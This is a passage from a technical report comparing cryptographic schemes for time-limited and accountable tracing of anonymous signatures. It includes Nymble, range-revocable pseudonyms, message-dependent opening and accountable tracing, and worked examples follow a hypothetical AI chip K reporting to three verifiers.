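The formal definition guarantees anonymity only for signatures made before the period of a released token. The anonymity game is like the 2004 one, but each token covers a single period. The attacker may not have the two members' tokens for the period of the disputed signature or any earlier one. It may request their tokens for later periods, and still should not be able to tell who signed. The definition therefore protects reports from before a revocation, but it doesn't cover a report that K signs on day 850 after the authority has released a token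 for days 781 to 810.

The proof seems to cover that report as well. It simulates the game for the attacker and shows that anyone who wins could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. The simulator guesses in advance which member and which period the attacker will choose. It can then calculate that member's token for every other period, including earlier ones. If the rules allowed the attacker to ask for earlier tokens, the simulator could supply them and the rest of the argument would still work.

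This is an inference from the proof, not a result that Nakanishi and Funabiki state. They say only, in their concluding remarks, that the scheme could easily be extended to exclude a member for specific intervals. In *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation and Backward Unlinkability in the Standard Model* (2009), Libert and Vergnaud noted that traceable signatures couldn't trace by period, and built a scheme that uses the same kind of token but doesn't need the random oracle model. They similarly wrote, also without proof, that their scheme "readily extends" to keeping both past and future periods anonymous.

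*Improving Revocation for Group Signature with Redactable Signature* (Sanders, 2021) gives a definition and a proof for a different scheme. One intended use was a transport pass that works only at weekends. The holder's key stops working on Monday and works again on Saturday, so signatures on both sides of a gap need protection. In Sanders's game, the attacker may obtain the two members' tokens for every period except the one when the disputed signature was made. The proof relies on a more specialised assumption than the 2005 one. Even so, anyone who wants closed windows for AI chips would do better to start from a scheme with a proof than to trust that an extension is easy.

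### Thirty-day periods and chip K

Suppose the group uses periods of 30 days. Day 800 falls in the period from day 781 to day 810. The authority can release K's token for that period alone, or for that period and all later ones. If the group used daily periods instead, the authority could also choose a narrower range, such as days 795 to 805. Each choice reveals a different number of K's reports across the three verifiers:

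| What the authority releases | Before day 800 | On day 800 | After day 800 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor without a time limit | 2,397 | 3 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Tokens from day 781 onward | 57 | 3 | 600 | 660 |
| Token for days 781–810 | 57 | 3 | 30 | 90 |
| Tokens for days 795–805 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 33 |

Even the open-ended trace from day 781 covers 78% fewer reports than the unlimited trapdoor, and none of the first owner's. Most of the 660 reports it does cover date from after the suspicious one, which may be useful if the authority wants to know whether the conduct continues. If it only wants to know whether the day 800 report was a measurement error, 33 reports may be enough.

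The first owner's privacy is protected partly by luck, because the sale took place at the end of day 600, which is also the end of a 30-day period. If it had taken place at the end of day 790, the token for days 781 to 810 would have revealed 30 of the first owner's reports along with 60 of the second owner's. With daily periods, the authority could have left out the first owner's days.

Coarse periods also cause a problem on the day of revocation. To block K at the end of day 800, the authority has to release the token for the current period, which also identifies the 57 reports K sent between days 781 and 799. To protect those reports, it has to leave K unblocked until day 811. *Using Range-Revocable Pseudonyms to Provide Backward Unlinkability in the Edge* (2023), by Correia, Correia and Rodrigues, notes that many systems revoke immediately, even though this loses privacy for the current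 period.

A time limit shortens the search. Each report includes its signing time, so the clerks would need to test only the reports from the chosen period. For days 781 to 810, that means 900,000 reports instead of 30 million. A leaked token also does less damage than a leaked trapdoor. If verifier 2 passes the token on to the other verifiers, they can identify K's reports from those 30 days in their archives, but not K's reports from any other days.

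### What shorter periods cost

Switching from 30-day to daily periods increases the number of periods in 1,000 days from 34 to 1,000. The group's public key in the 2005 scheme grows accordingly, because it contains a value for each period. The lists of tokens grow too. To exclude K from day 781 onward, the manager publishes 8 tokens with 30-day periods and 220 with daily ones.

Nakanishi and Funabiki reduced the number of tokens by grouping periods into blocks. With 32 blocks of 32 days, K would put two pairs of values in each report, one tied to the day and the other to the block. A single block token is then enough to recognise K's reports from all 32 days. Day 781 falls within the 25th block, so the manager would publish 20 daily tokens for the rest of that block and 7 block tokens for the later blocks, a total of 27 instead of 220. The manager can't use a token for the 25th block because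 it would also reveal what K sent from day 769 to day 780. The second pair of values adds about 190 bytes to a signature that was 362 bytes long at the key sizes of the time.

In a variant of their scheme, Libert and Vergnaud keep the public key the same size however many periods there are. The group publishes three fixed values, from which anyone can calculate what they need for a given period. A token then consists of two values instead of one.

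The public key in Sanders's scheme still grows with the number of periods. With about 1,000 daily periods, the key takes up 191 KB and a signature about 300 bytes. The 11 tokens for days 795 to 805 would take up about 1 KB. An operator of AI chips would hardly notice these sizes, so there is little reason to accept 30-day periods to save space.

Dividing 1,000 days into one-minute periods would give 1.44 million periods and increase Sanders's public key to about 275 MB. Chips that report once a day to each verifier don't need such short periods. A car that sends signed messages all day might, because ten minutes of linked messages can show where it went.

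### Pseudonyms for any time slot

Range-revocable pseudonyms make very short periods practical. Here, a pseudonym is a disposable key pair with a certificate from a manager. The certificate shows that the holder is a legitimate client without revealing which one. The client uses a different pseudonym each time so verifiers can't link its visits.

Earlier systems protect a revoked client's past activity by tying each pseudonym to a short time slot, an approach that carmakers have tried in pilot projects for vehicle certificates. A client then has to carry a pseudonym for every slot in which it might need one. Correia and colleagues give the example of someone who visits a shop and later a hospital on the same day. If the visits could be 20 minutes apart, slots have to last 20 minutes and the client needs 72 pseudonyms for the day. If they could be 5 minutes apart, it needs 288. With range-revocable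 pseudonyms, the client needs only 2, one for each visit, because each pseudonym works in any slot that day.

The manager can revoke a pseudonym for some slots and not others. Each pseudonym comes with a binary tree whose leaves are the day's slots. Each node in the tree has a latchkey, which is the pseudonym's signature on that node's name. To authenticate, the client presents the latchkeys on the path from the current slot up to the root, and the verifier checks that they are all genuine.

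For an hour divided into four 15-minute slots, the tree has a root for the whole hour, a point for each half-hour and a leaf for each slot. A client that authenticates at minute 12 presents the latchkeys for minutes 0–15, minutes 0–30 and the whole hour. If the manager revokes the client from minute 15 onward, it publishes hashes of the latchkeys for minutes 15–30 and minutes 30–60. Every later slot has one of these on its path, so the verifier will reject the client. The earlier visit used neither, so nobody can connect it with the revocation. The manager must not publish the latchkey for the whole hour, since the client has already shown it.

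To revoke everything from one slot to the end of the day, the manager needs at most one latchkey for each level of the tree. Doubling the number of slots adds only one level, so the list of latchkeys grows with the logarithm of the number of slots. In the example of the shop and the hospital, the tree has about 6 levels with 20-minute slots and about 8 with 5-minute slots. The manager has to revoke both pseudonyms, so the list has at most about 12 or 16 latchkeys. Revoking a range that stops before the end of the day can take about twice as many.

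Correia and colleagues tested this in EDGAR, an access-control system for connected vehicles. They used records of real taxi journeys in Porto, where some taxis needed 692 pseudonyms a day because they changed them at every junction. With one-minute slots, a day's revocation list took 15 KB, compared with 35 KB for an earlier system that tied pseudonyms to slots. For a year, the figures were 51 MB and 508 MB. The earlier system did slightly better when the slots were long. Authentication took between 0.5 and 3.5 milliseconds. The longest time was for a tree of 32 levels, which is enough to cover decades of one-second slots.

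EDGAR doesn't use the full flexibility of its pseudonyms. It always revokes a client until the end of the current validity period, such as a day, and for all of the next one, so a revocation never ends early.

### Using them to trace a chip

The published hashes don't name the client, and a list normally mixes the latchkeys of many revoked clients, so a verifier that finds a match learns only that the client is one of them. But the manager could make a list that contains only K's latchkeys for days 795 to 805, and a verifier that had kept its records could check them against that list. The matches would be K's 33 reports from those days, and K's other reports would stay anonymous. This use is an inference from the design. For tracing, Correia and colleagues only sketch a form of what this report calls opening, in which a verifier submits a used credential and the manager works out whose it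 was. They didn't implement it.

A list for tracing would have to be exact. EDGAR compresses its lists with Bloom filters, which sometimes produce false matches. In one of the worked examples, this happens for about 6 credentials in 1,000. A vehicle that is wrongly rejected can try another pseudonym, so a few spare ones solve the problem. In a trace, however, the group sends 330,000 reports between days 795 and 805, and at that rate the filter would wrongly attribute about 2,000 of them to K, against 33 correct matches. A plain list of hashes avoids this and would be short enough for a single chip.

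Range-revocable pseudonyms are also poorly suited to chips that report on a fixed schedule. Suppose K receives pseudonyms for 30 days at a time and sends three reports a day. It needs 90 pseudonyms, and it could use any of them on any day. To mark K for days 795 to 805, the manager has to cover all 90 with 3 latchkeys each, for a total of 270 entries. If each pseudonym were valid on only one day, 33 entries would be enough. Range-revocable pseudonyms are the better choice if chips report at unpredictable times and slots last a minute, because K would then need 3 pseudonyms a day instead of at least 1,440 that are each valid for one slot.

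The manager is the weakest part of the system because it can recreate every pseudonym from the client's secret identifier, the dates and a serial number, and so can identify anyone at any time. Correia and colleagues therefore run this part of the software in a secure enclave, an area of an Intel processor that is meant to keep its contents secret even from the machine's owner. They mention known attacks on such enclaves but treat defending against them as a separate problem. An attacker who extracted the client identifiers from the enclave could recreate the latchkeys for every slot, so the time limits would no longer protect anyone.

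### Clocks and immediate revocation

Schemes that tie tracing to a period depend on the chip and the verifier agreeing on the time. Correia, Santos and Rodrigues (2025), in *LARA*, note that authentication can fail when the two clocks fall in different slots, and that shorter slots make this worse. Even with short slots, the manager has to choose between revoking a client at once and protecting what it did earlier in the slot. *LARA* gives each revocation list a random number instead of a date. The client signs this number with its pseudonym's key, and the verifier checks whether the result is on the list. The signature can't be checked against any other list, so a new list can take effect immediately without exposing earlier visits. However, the manager has to recalculate the entries for all revoked pseudonyms every time it issues a list.

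Some designers instead accept a delay in cutting a user off. *bpK#* (2026), a proposal for pseudonyms in national electronic identity systems, suggests adding a counter to each user's credential that goes up at regular intervals. Users who need to connect a new pseudonym with an old one could prove that both belong to the same person, without revealing who it is. Cutting someone off immediately would take more elaborate methods, often with considerable overheads.

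For AI chips with daily periods, neither problem is serious. A clock a few minutes wrong affects only reports sent around midnight. If the authority revokes K as soon as it opens the report for day 800, that day's token can expose at most two other reports.

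## Nymble: blocking a user at one website for the rest of the day

A token for days 781 to 810 works at all three verifiers, whereas Nymble limits a revelation to one verifier and one stretch of time. *Nymble* (Johnson, Kapadia and colleagues, 2007) describes the system, which researchers at Dartmouth College designed for websites.

Websites usually deal with vandals by blocking their IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. They can't do this to a vandal who uses Tor, which passes a user's traffic through several relays so that a website sees only the last relay's address. Wikipedia and Slashdot therefore stopped everyone from contributing through Tor. Henry, Henry and Goldberg (2010) point out in *Making a Nymbler Nymble using VERBS* that this also blocks the volunteers who run the relays, because their own traffic comes from the same address as the relay's.

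A traceable signature would let a website recognise a vandal, but also find everything that person had done there before. Johnson and colleagues called this "unnecessarily drastic" for a website that only wants to keep someone out.

### Two managers who each know half

A user first connects to a pseudonym manager without using Tor, so the manager receives the user's IP address. The manager calculates a pseudonym from the address, the date and a secret key. Anyone who connects from the same address on the same day gets the same pseudonym, so a vandal can't escape a block by registering again. The pseudonym manager never learns which websites the user wants to visit.

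The user then connects through Tor to a nymble manager, presents the pseudonym and names a website. The manager can check that the pseudonym is genuine, but it doesn't see the user's address. It gives the user a set of tickets, each valid at that website for one period. The designers suggest five-minute periods within a one-day window, which makes 288 tickets. The website can check that a ticket is genuine, but it can't tell which tickets belong to the same user.

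If someone defaces a page, the website sends the ticket from that visit to the nymble manager and gets what it needs to recognise the user's later tickets. The website doesn't have to prove anything, whereas in Lacan the authority acts only if a contract has been broken. Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues (2011) argue in the journal paper *Nymble* that a website can be allowed to block people for any reason because the block reveals neither their names nor their earlier visits.

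### A chain of seeds by hand

The nymble manager calculates a starting seed for each combination of user, website and window. A hash function f turns each seed into the next one, and another hash function g turns each seed into the number on that period's ticket.

For a small example, let f square the seed and keep the remainder after division by 253, and let g multiply the seed by 7 and keep the last two digits. With a starting seed of 5, the first five periods are:

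| Period | Seed | Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5² = 25 | 7 · 25 = 175, so 75 |
| 2 | 25² = 625, which leaves 119 | 7 · 119 = 833, so 33 |
| 3 | 119² = 14,161, which leaves 246 | 7 · 246 = 1,722, so 22 |
| 4 | 246² = 60,516, which leaves 49 | 7 · 49 = 343, so 43 |
| 5 | 49² = 2,401, which leaves 124 | 7 · 124 = 868, so 68 |

Suppose the user defaces a page in period 2, using ticket 33, and the website complains in period 4. The ticket contains its own seed, 119, encrypted so that only the nymble manager can read it. The manager applies f twice and gives the website the result, 49. The website uses 49 to calculate that the user's current ticket is 43 and the next will be 68, and it turns away anyone who presents either. Ticket 22 stays anonymous, even though the user presented it after defacing the page, because the website can't work backwards from 49.

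With numbers this small, the website could work backwards. Only 7, 62, 191 and 246 leave a remainder of 49 when squared and divided by 253, so the website could calculate their tickets (49, 34, 37 and 22) and look for them in its records for period 3. But Nymble's actual hash functions produce 256-bit numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to reverse them.

The seed is also useless at any other website, because the starting seed depends on the website's name. The next day, every user gets a new starting seed and all blocks end.

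### Chip K in a 30-day window

Suppose the chips use Nymble with 30-day windows and one-day periods. Verifier 2 receives the suspicious report on day 800 and complains on day 801, since Nymble accepts complaints only about earlier periods. It gets K's seed for day 801 and can recognise K's reports until the window ends on day 810. Including the report it complained about, it can link 11 reports, but it doesn't learn that K sent them. The 19 reports K sent it earlier in the window stay anonymous, as does everything K sent to the other two verifiers. A token for the same window would have revealed 90 reports.

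Verifier 2 can link one fewer report for each day it delays its complaint. If it complains on day 805, it can link only seven. A complaint must also come in the same window as the offence, so if K misbehaves on day 810, verifier 2 can do nothing.

The figure of 11 assumes that K has to keep reporting. In Nymble, the user's software downloads the website's list of blocked users and checks it before showing a ticket. If the user is on the list, the software disconnects, and the website learns only that some blocked user tried to visit. If K could do the same, verifier 2 would receive 9,999 reports a day instead of 10,000 and would have nothing to link.

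Compulsory reporting also weakens another Nymble protection. When a website complains about two tickets from the same user, the manager returns a real seed for one and a random number for the other, so the website can't tell that both visits were by one person. Blocked users stay away, so the website never finds out which of its seeds are fake. But if every chip has to report daily, verifier 2 will notice the next day that one of its seeds matches no report, and can conclude that it complained about the same chip twice.

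### A millisecond per visit

Tsang and colleagues tested Nymble on a laptop with a list of 500 blocked users. The website took less than a millisecond to check a ticket, and the nymble manager took about 9 milliseconds to make a day's tickets, which totaled 59 KB. The whole procedure, including both managers, took about half a second on a local network and two seconds with a remote server.

They compared this with the scheme that Boneh and Shacham published in 2004, in which a website has to calculate two pairings for each blocked user, plus three more. With 1,000 blocked users, each visit requires 2,003 pairings. Each pairing takes tens of milliseconds, so a visitor would wait tens of seconds, compared with about a millisecond with Nymble. This is an estimate from published pairing speeds, as they didn't run the two systems side by side, but the gap is so large that errors in the estimate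 are unlikely to change the conclusion.

Speed matters much less for chips because Verifier 2 receives 10,000 reports a day and nobody is waiting for a page to load. At 20 seconds per report, three processor cores could keep up. Nymble would need about ten seconds a day on one core, but the better reason to use it is that it reveals less.

### Why the designers let every block expire

The Nymble project's *Nymble Overview* gives two reasons for ending every block with the window. It calls them dynamism and forgiveness.

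Dynamism refers to IP addresses passing from one user to another as internet providers reassign them. The next person to use a blocked address gets the same pseudonym and tickets, and is therefore blocked too. With a one-day window, an innocent person is blocked until midnight at worst.

A chip's buyer would inherit a block in the same way. Suppose verifier 2 blocked K on day 585 and the first owner sold K at the end of day 590 instead of day 600. The window runs from day 571 to day 600, so verifier 2 would reject the second owner's reports for ten days. The second owner could also obtain K's tickets for the whole window, including the 20 days before the sale. With those tickets and a copy of verifier 2's archive, the second owner could pick out the first owner's reports from those 20 days.

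But chips change hands much less often than addresses do. In K's 1,000 days, a new window begins 33 times, but K is sold only once. A sale also leaves paperwork, so the managers could give K a new pseudonym when they learn of the sale. The danger to innocent buyers is therefore a good reason to end a block when a chip is sold, but not every 30 days.

On forgiveness, Henry and Goldberg (2010) describe blocking as "preventative, not retributive" in *Extending Nymble-like Systems*. They say a block's length should depend on how likely the user is to offend again and how much harm that would do, and they note that about a day is usually enough to end an edit war on Wikipedia. Some problems with chips are also short-lived, such as a faulty firmware update that the operator fixes within a week. However, a chip smuggled abroad will probably still be abroad on day 811, and Verifier 2 would have to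 catch it again without being able to tell that it was the same chip.

Henry and Goldberg therefore designed longer blocks for serious cases. When users request new tickets, they prove in zero knowledge that they are not on the website's list from an earlier window. With 10,000 entries on the list, the proof took the user about 1.1 seconds and the manager 0.9 seconds. The proof requires the secret value that belonged to the user's address in that earlier window, which also lets the user recognise blocks against whoever had the address then. If chips used this method, K's second owner could learn whether a verifier had blocked K under the first owner. The designers must choose how many past windows to include, and each extra one exposes more of the previous owner's record.

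### If the managers share their records

Nymble's privacy depends on its two managers, the pseudonym manager and the nymble manager, keeping their records apart. According to Lofgren and Hopper's *BNymble*, the two managers can together work out which users connect to which websites. The nymble manager and a website can link all of a user's visits to that site within a window. If both managers and the website cooperate, they can identify every user and everything each one did on the site. The pseudonym manager and a website gain nothing from cooperating without the nymble manager.

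Theft of the pseudonym manager's key would also be dangerous. Henry and Goldberg point out in *Formalizing Anonymous Blacklisting Systems* that there are only about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, so someone with the key could calculate the pseudonym for every address and look for a match. Doing the same for 10,000 chip serial numbers would take almost no time. The pseudonym would be safer if it depended on a secret key inside the chip, which an attacker couldn't guess.

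Three later systems reduce the need to trust the managers:

- **Nymbler** lets users make their own tickets. The nymble manager signs each ticket without seeing it, after the user proves in zero knowledge that it is correct.
- **Jack** has the user encrypt a pseudonym for each visit and prove to the website that it isn't on the list of blocked users.
- **BNymble** changes only the registration. The pseudonym manager signs a random number without seeing it, and the user shows the signed number to the nymble manager instead of a pseudonym.

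In all three, the managers can no longer match users to websites by comparing records. Lofgren and Hopper measured the cost of the cryptography on one machine, in milliseconds:

| Step | Nymble | BNymble | Jack | Nymbler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering, once per window | 0.0008 | 0.70 | 9.12 | 9.12 |
| Obtaining one ticket | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 264 | 649 |
| Checking one ticket | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 208 | 0.0011 |

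Computing a day's 288 tickets for one website takes about three minutes with Nymbler and less than a millisecond with Nymble. Nymbler's three minutes would be a heavy burden for a popular website's users and for the manager. But K needs only 90 tickets per window for its three verifiers, which would take about a minute a month with Nymbler.

BNymble needs far less computation, adding only 11% to Nymble's total if windows last a week. But its pseudonym manager has to keep a log of registered addresses, which Lofgren and Hopper consider undesirable because it shows who uses the system. If chips have to report, the log would simply list all of them. BNymble still lets the nymble manager and a website link a user's visits within a window.

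Nymbler discourages this kind of linking by making it slow. To act on a complaint, the manager has to solve a discrete logarithm, which is feasible with its private key but still takes work. Henry and colleagues chose the numbers so that this would take about a minute on 32 cores. That might protect a website with a huge number of visitors, but it does little for 10,000 chips. In a week, the manager could do the calculation once for every chip and sort all the reports that verifier 2 received in one window.

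The delay is adjustable, though, and Henry and Goldberg suggest basing it on how many complaints the manager expects. If the manager expects ten per window, each calculation could take almost three days, and sorting all the chips' reports for one window would take about 80 years on the same hardware. But verifier 2 would also have to wait three days for K's seed.

### When an authority needs the name

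A website benefits when nobody can identify a blocked user, but a regulator investigating K will probably need to know which chip it is. The original Nymble allows this through the weakness that its successors removed. The nymble manager can find the pseudonym behind the ticket of day 800, and the pseudonym manager can then find the chip behind that pseudonym. If the two managers were separate public bodies, neither could identify a chip without the other's consent.

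The same cooperation would let them find all 90 of K's reports from that window, so the managers would need rules about what to hand over. In the 2011 design, both managers erase their keys when a new window starts. If they do this, they can identify K only until the end of day 810. After that, nobody could open a report from that window, however strong the evidence.

### One offender at several verifiers

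Verifiers can't combine their archives because each seed works for only one verifier. If verifier 2 leaks K's seed, the others can't use it, whereas they could use a leaked trapdoor or token. In Nymble, this protection depends on the nymble manager, which could calculate K's seeds for all three verifiers. In Nymbler, the manager can't connect a chip's tickets for different verifiers, even after solving the discrete logarithm.

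The limit also makes it harder to notice a pattern. Suppose K sends each verifier one odd location measurement in the same week. Each might blame network trouble, because none can tell that all three measurements came from the same chip. If all three complained, the nymble manager in the original system could tell by matching the tickets to K's pseudonym. A reporting system could require the manager to compare complaints and raise an alarm when several concern one chip, which Nymble itself doesn't do.

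Websites with a common owner have a similar problem. The Wikimedia Foundation might want to block a vandal from both Wikipedia and Wiktionary. If the two sites registered with Nymble under one name, a single complaint would block the vandal from both, but the sites could then link each user's visits to one site with their visits to the other during the same period. Henry and Goldberg's method for longer blocks avoids this. A user who wants tickets for Wiktionary proves that they are not on Wikipedia's list of long-term blocks, and neither site can link the user's visits.

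Verifier 1 could use this method to block K because verifier 2 had done so. But verifier 1 still couldn't find the reports K had already sent it, so it would have no evidence to add to verifier 2's.

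## Opening limited by message or by a choice made in advance

Someone with an ordinary opening key can open all 30 million reports and sort them by chip, even if the rules forbid it. Two newer kinds of group signature limit this cryptographically. In message-dependent opening, a second authority has to approve the text of a report before the opener can identify which chip signed it. In accountable tracing, the manager chooses in advance which chips it will be able to identify and must later be able to prove what it chose.

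### A second authority approves the text

Yusuke Sakai and others proposed message-dependent opening in 2012. Emura, Hanaoka and colleagues (2019) give the full account in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*. The opener and a new authority called the admitter each have their own key. If verifier 2 complains about the report of day 800, the admitter reads the report and decides whether the complaint justifies identifying the signer. If so, it uses its key to calculate a token for that exact text. The opener needs the token, its own key and the signature to find out that chip K signed.

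The scheme relies on identity-based encryption, in which any text, such as an email address, can serve as a public key, and a central office calculates the matching private key on request. Here the report's text is the public key and the admitter is the central office. In Libert and Joye's *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, K encrypts its identity with the report's text as the key, then encrypts the result under the opener's key. K also proves in zero knowledge that it did this correctly. The token is the private key for the inner layer.

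Emura and colleagues proved that designers can't avoid this machinery, because any secure scheme of this kind can be turned into identity-based encryption. The conversion uses a group of two members and publishes everything except the admitter's key. To send Alice a secret bit, the sender signs the word "Alice" as member 1 for a 0 or as member 2 for a 1. Only someone with the token for "Alice" can tell which member signed, and so read the bit.

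### What each authority can learn alone

The definitions include a separate anonymity game for each authority. In the opener's game, the attacker has the opening key and can get tokens for any text except the disputed one. In the admitter's game, the attacker has the admitter's key and can ask for the signer of any signature except the disputed one. In both games, the attacker must be unable to tell whether K or another chip signed.

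Reports stay anonymous even though the attacker also receives every member's signing key. A second owner who extracts K's key therefore can't recognise the reports K signed before the sale, whereas in the 2005 scheme with tokens for periods, the extracted key would let them do so.

Neither game gives the attacker both authorities' keys, since the two authorities together can open anything. Ling, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) raise this as an objection in *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices*. The two authorities still can't frame an honest chip, even together.

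Emura and colleagues also assume an honest setup, in which one party generates all the keys, including the members' signing keys. A manufacturer in that position could keep copies and open every report by itself. Their group is fixed from the start, but factories keep producing chips. *Dynamic Group Signatures with Message Dependent Opening and Non-Interactive Signing* (Anada, Fukumitsu and Hasegawa, 2023) lets members join later. An earlier scheme allowed this too, but signers had to contact the admitter for every signature, which weakened their anonymity against it.

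### Forty chips with the same report

A token is tied to a message, so it works on every signature on that message. Emura and colleagues give the example of a car park where each driver signs the date on entering. If someone commits a murder there, one token for the date lets the opener identify everyone who came that day. The police may want this, but Ling and colleagues object that it exposes innocent people who signed the same message.

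Suppose K and 39 other chips have sent all three verifiers the same statement about their firmware every day from day 501 to day 800, and no other chip has sent it. The admitter issues one token for the text of K's report to verifier 2 on day 800. How much this reveals depends on what else the text contains:

| Text of the report | Chips identified | Reports identified | From K's first owner |
|---|---|---|---|
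| Statement only | 40 | 36,000 | 300 |
| Statement and date | 40 | 120 | 0 |
| Statement, date and verifier's name | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| The same, with a unique number | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the statement is undated, opening one report partially traces 40 chips. The trace can continue indefinitely, because the opener can use the token on later reports with the same text, even if the admitter has since erased its key.

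Chip reports normally include a nonce to show that they are fresh. If the verifier sends each chip a different nonce, every report's text is unique. But a verifier could save effort by sending all chips the same nonce each day. This would still stop an operator from reusing yesterday's report, but one token would again identify all 40 chips. Operators would be safer if each chip added a long random number of its own, because the verifier then couldn't make one token identify many chips.

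With unique numbers, message-dependent opening loses its main practical advantage over splitting an opening key among several officials, which is that one token can cover any number of signatures on the same text. With a split key, the officials have to cooperate on each signature. If all 40 chips had dangerous firmware and a regulator wanted to find them, the admitter would have to issue 40 tokens instead of one. This is little work, and it lets the admitter consider each case.

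The opener also can no longer trace K by brute force, since sorting every report by chip would take 30 million tokens. Libert and Joye suggest that an authority could first identify the signers of a suspicious message and then use traceable signatures to find everything else they signed. For K, that would bring back the first owner's 1,800 reports.

The admitter needs oversight too. Watanabe and Emura (2026), in *On Publicly Verifiable Tokens in Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening*, define a token as publicly verifiable if anyone can check, without the opener's key, that it works for opening. They show that three existing schemes meet this definition. An admitter could therefore publish its tokens for operators to check, but this wouldn't prove that it had issued no others in secret.

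Signature size depends heavily on the design. One scheme by Emura and colleagues has signatures of about 455 bytes and no limit on tokens, but it relies on the random oracle model and its key sizes are too small by today's standards. Their scheme without random oracles has signatures of about 10 kB and limits how many tokens the admitter can issue. Libert and Joye removed that limit, but their signatures take 68 kB in a group of a million.

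### Two escrow keys that look alike

Kohlweiss and Miers (2015), in *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow*, start from the view that nobody should be trusted with a key that opens everything. They think the prospect of detection is enough to deter mass surveillance, so they don't try to prevent an authority from abusing its power. In their accountable tracing signatures, the manager decides at enrolment, and again at each certificate renewal, whether a member is traceable.

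The manager has two public escrow keys. It knows the private key for the first, the tracing key, but nobody knows the private key for the second, here called the blank key. To enrol K, the manager picks one of the two public keys, disguises it with a random number, and certifies the result as K's own escrow key. K encrypts its identity under this key in every report and proves that it did so. The manager can read the identity only if it made K's key from the tracing key.

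For a small example, calculate modulo 23. The tracing key is (2, 8), and the manager's private key is 3 because 2³ = 8. The blank key is (2, 13). The manager disguises a key by raising both numbers to a random power, here 4. To encrypt its identity, say the number 9, K raises both numbers of its escrow key to a random power of its own, here 2, and multiplies the second by 9. To decrypt, the manager divides the second number by the cube of the first:

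| | K is traceable | K is not traceable |
|---|---|---|
| Starting key | (2, 8) | (2, 13) |
| K's escrow key | (16, 2) | (16, 18) |
| K's encrypted identity | (3, 13) | (3, 18) |
| Result of decrypting | 9 | 16 |

K sees only (16, 2) or (16, 18). With numbers of realistic size, K can't tell which starting key the manager used if the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem is hard. So a suspect can't learn that the manager is tracing it.

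When the manager has to account for its choice, it reveals the exponent 4. If K was untraceable, its operator raises the blank key (2, 13) to the fourth power, gets (16, 18), and sees that it matches. If K was traceable, the manager can't claim that it was untraceable, because it would need a power that turns (2, 13) into (16, 2), and every power that turns 2 into 16 turns 13 into 18.

A manager might still reveal a false number and accuse the operator of swapping the escrow key. Ling and colleagues point out that the manager's signature on the key, made at enrolment, rules this out. The blank key is the most delicate part, because anyone who secretly kept its private key could identify the chips that the manager had truthfully declared untraceable, and the accounting would not show it.

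### When suspicion comes after the report

Suppose certificates last 30 days and the manager made K untraceable on day 781. Nobody can open the report of day 800, however strong the evidence. The manager can make K traceable at the next renewal, on day 811, but it doesn't know that K signed the report. To identify the signer if it misbehaves again, the manager would have to make all 10,000 chips traceable and later admit having done so.

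The basic scheme therefore works best when a known chip is under suspicion, for example because shipping records suggest that someone has taken it abroad. If the manager had chosen K on day 781 for such a reason, it could have opened all 90 of K's reports from that period and none of the first owner's.

Kohlweiss and Miers also outline an extension that lets the manager open a suspect's earlier reports. The chip and the manager each hold a share of the private key for the chip's escrow key, and the chip sends the manager an encrypted copy of its share. At every renewal, the manager has the chip decrypt a disguised value. This value is normally meaningless, but for a suspect it is the chip's old share, and the chip can't detect which it is decrypting. The manager then combines the two shares to open the earlier reports.

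Unless the manager is tracing the chip, each renewal only disguises the same key again. If the manager recovered K's share on day 811, it could open all 2,430 reports K had sent by then, including the first owner's 1,800. K would need a new key at the sale to prevent this. The manager would also have to test each of the 24.3 million reports in the archive to find K's. To identify the unknown signer of the day 800 report, it might have to recover the shares of thousands of chips, and the later accounting would reveal those recoveries. This kind of search doesn't work on a chip that never renews its certificate.

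### What an honest operator can check

To confirm that K was untraceable, an operator needs K's certificates and the manager's random numbers, but no secret from inside the chip. After selling K, the first owner could therefore still check its own 600 days if it had kept copies of the certificates. By contrast, only the current owner can claim or deny a report under a traceable signature.

The manager may have good reason to keep a current investigation secret. Kohlweiss and Miers suggest putting every escrow key in a public ledger, so that the manager can prove in zero knowledge that it is tracing less than a certain fraction of members. A regulator could show that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 chips were traceable, without revealing which ones.

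| | Message-dependent opening | Accountable tracing, basic version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is exposed | Every chip that signed the approved text | Every chip the manager chose, in all its reports until renewal |
| What to decide beforehand | The format of reports | Which chips to trace |
| Opening the day 800 report if nobody suspected K | Possible | Impossible |
| What an honest operator can check | Whether published tokens are genuine | Whether its own chip was traceable |
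| What dishonest authorities can do | Open everything in secret, if both cooperate | Trace every chip until they have to account for it |

For the case of K, message-dependent opening with unique numbers fits better, because the investigation starts with a report from an unknown chip. Accountable tracing is also further from practical use. Kohlweiss and Miers report signatures of 11 to 45 kB and call their scheme mostly theoretical. Ling and colleagues built a version based on lattice problems to resist quantum computers, but they say it is also far from practical.

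### Letting the signer limit the opening

In both designs, the authorities decide whom to identify. *Bifurcated Signatures*, by Libert, Nguyen and colleagues, replaces that decision with a rule that everyone knows before signing. The rule can depend on the message, the signer's identity and facts hidden from the verifier. In one example, payments are traceable only if they exceed a certain amount and go between two particular countries. The signer proves that it followed the rule, but the verifier can't tell whether the signature is traceable. If it isn't, nobody can identify the signer, even with the authorities' keys and unlimited computing power.

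This could keep a chip's location secret. If a rule made a report traceable only when the chip was outside its licensed country, the authority could try to open every report, without needing a suspicion first, and would identify only the chips that were abroad. However, a faulty location measurement would automatically expose an honest operator, and if the day 800 report were suspicious for a reason that the rule didn't cover, nobody could open it. The operator would also know in advance that a report was traceable, and might not send it.

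Opening can also reveal only a chosen part of the signer's identity. In *Multimodal Private Signatures*, by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, the opener might learn the signer's country for a medium-sized payment and name for a large one. The signer again knows beforehand what the opener will learn. An authority investigating a minor irregularity might likewise learn only which country a chip was licensed for. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) improved the lattice version in *Improved Multimodal Private Signatures from Lattices*.

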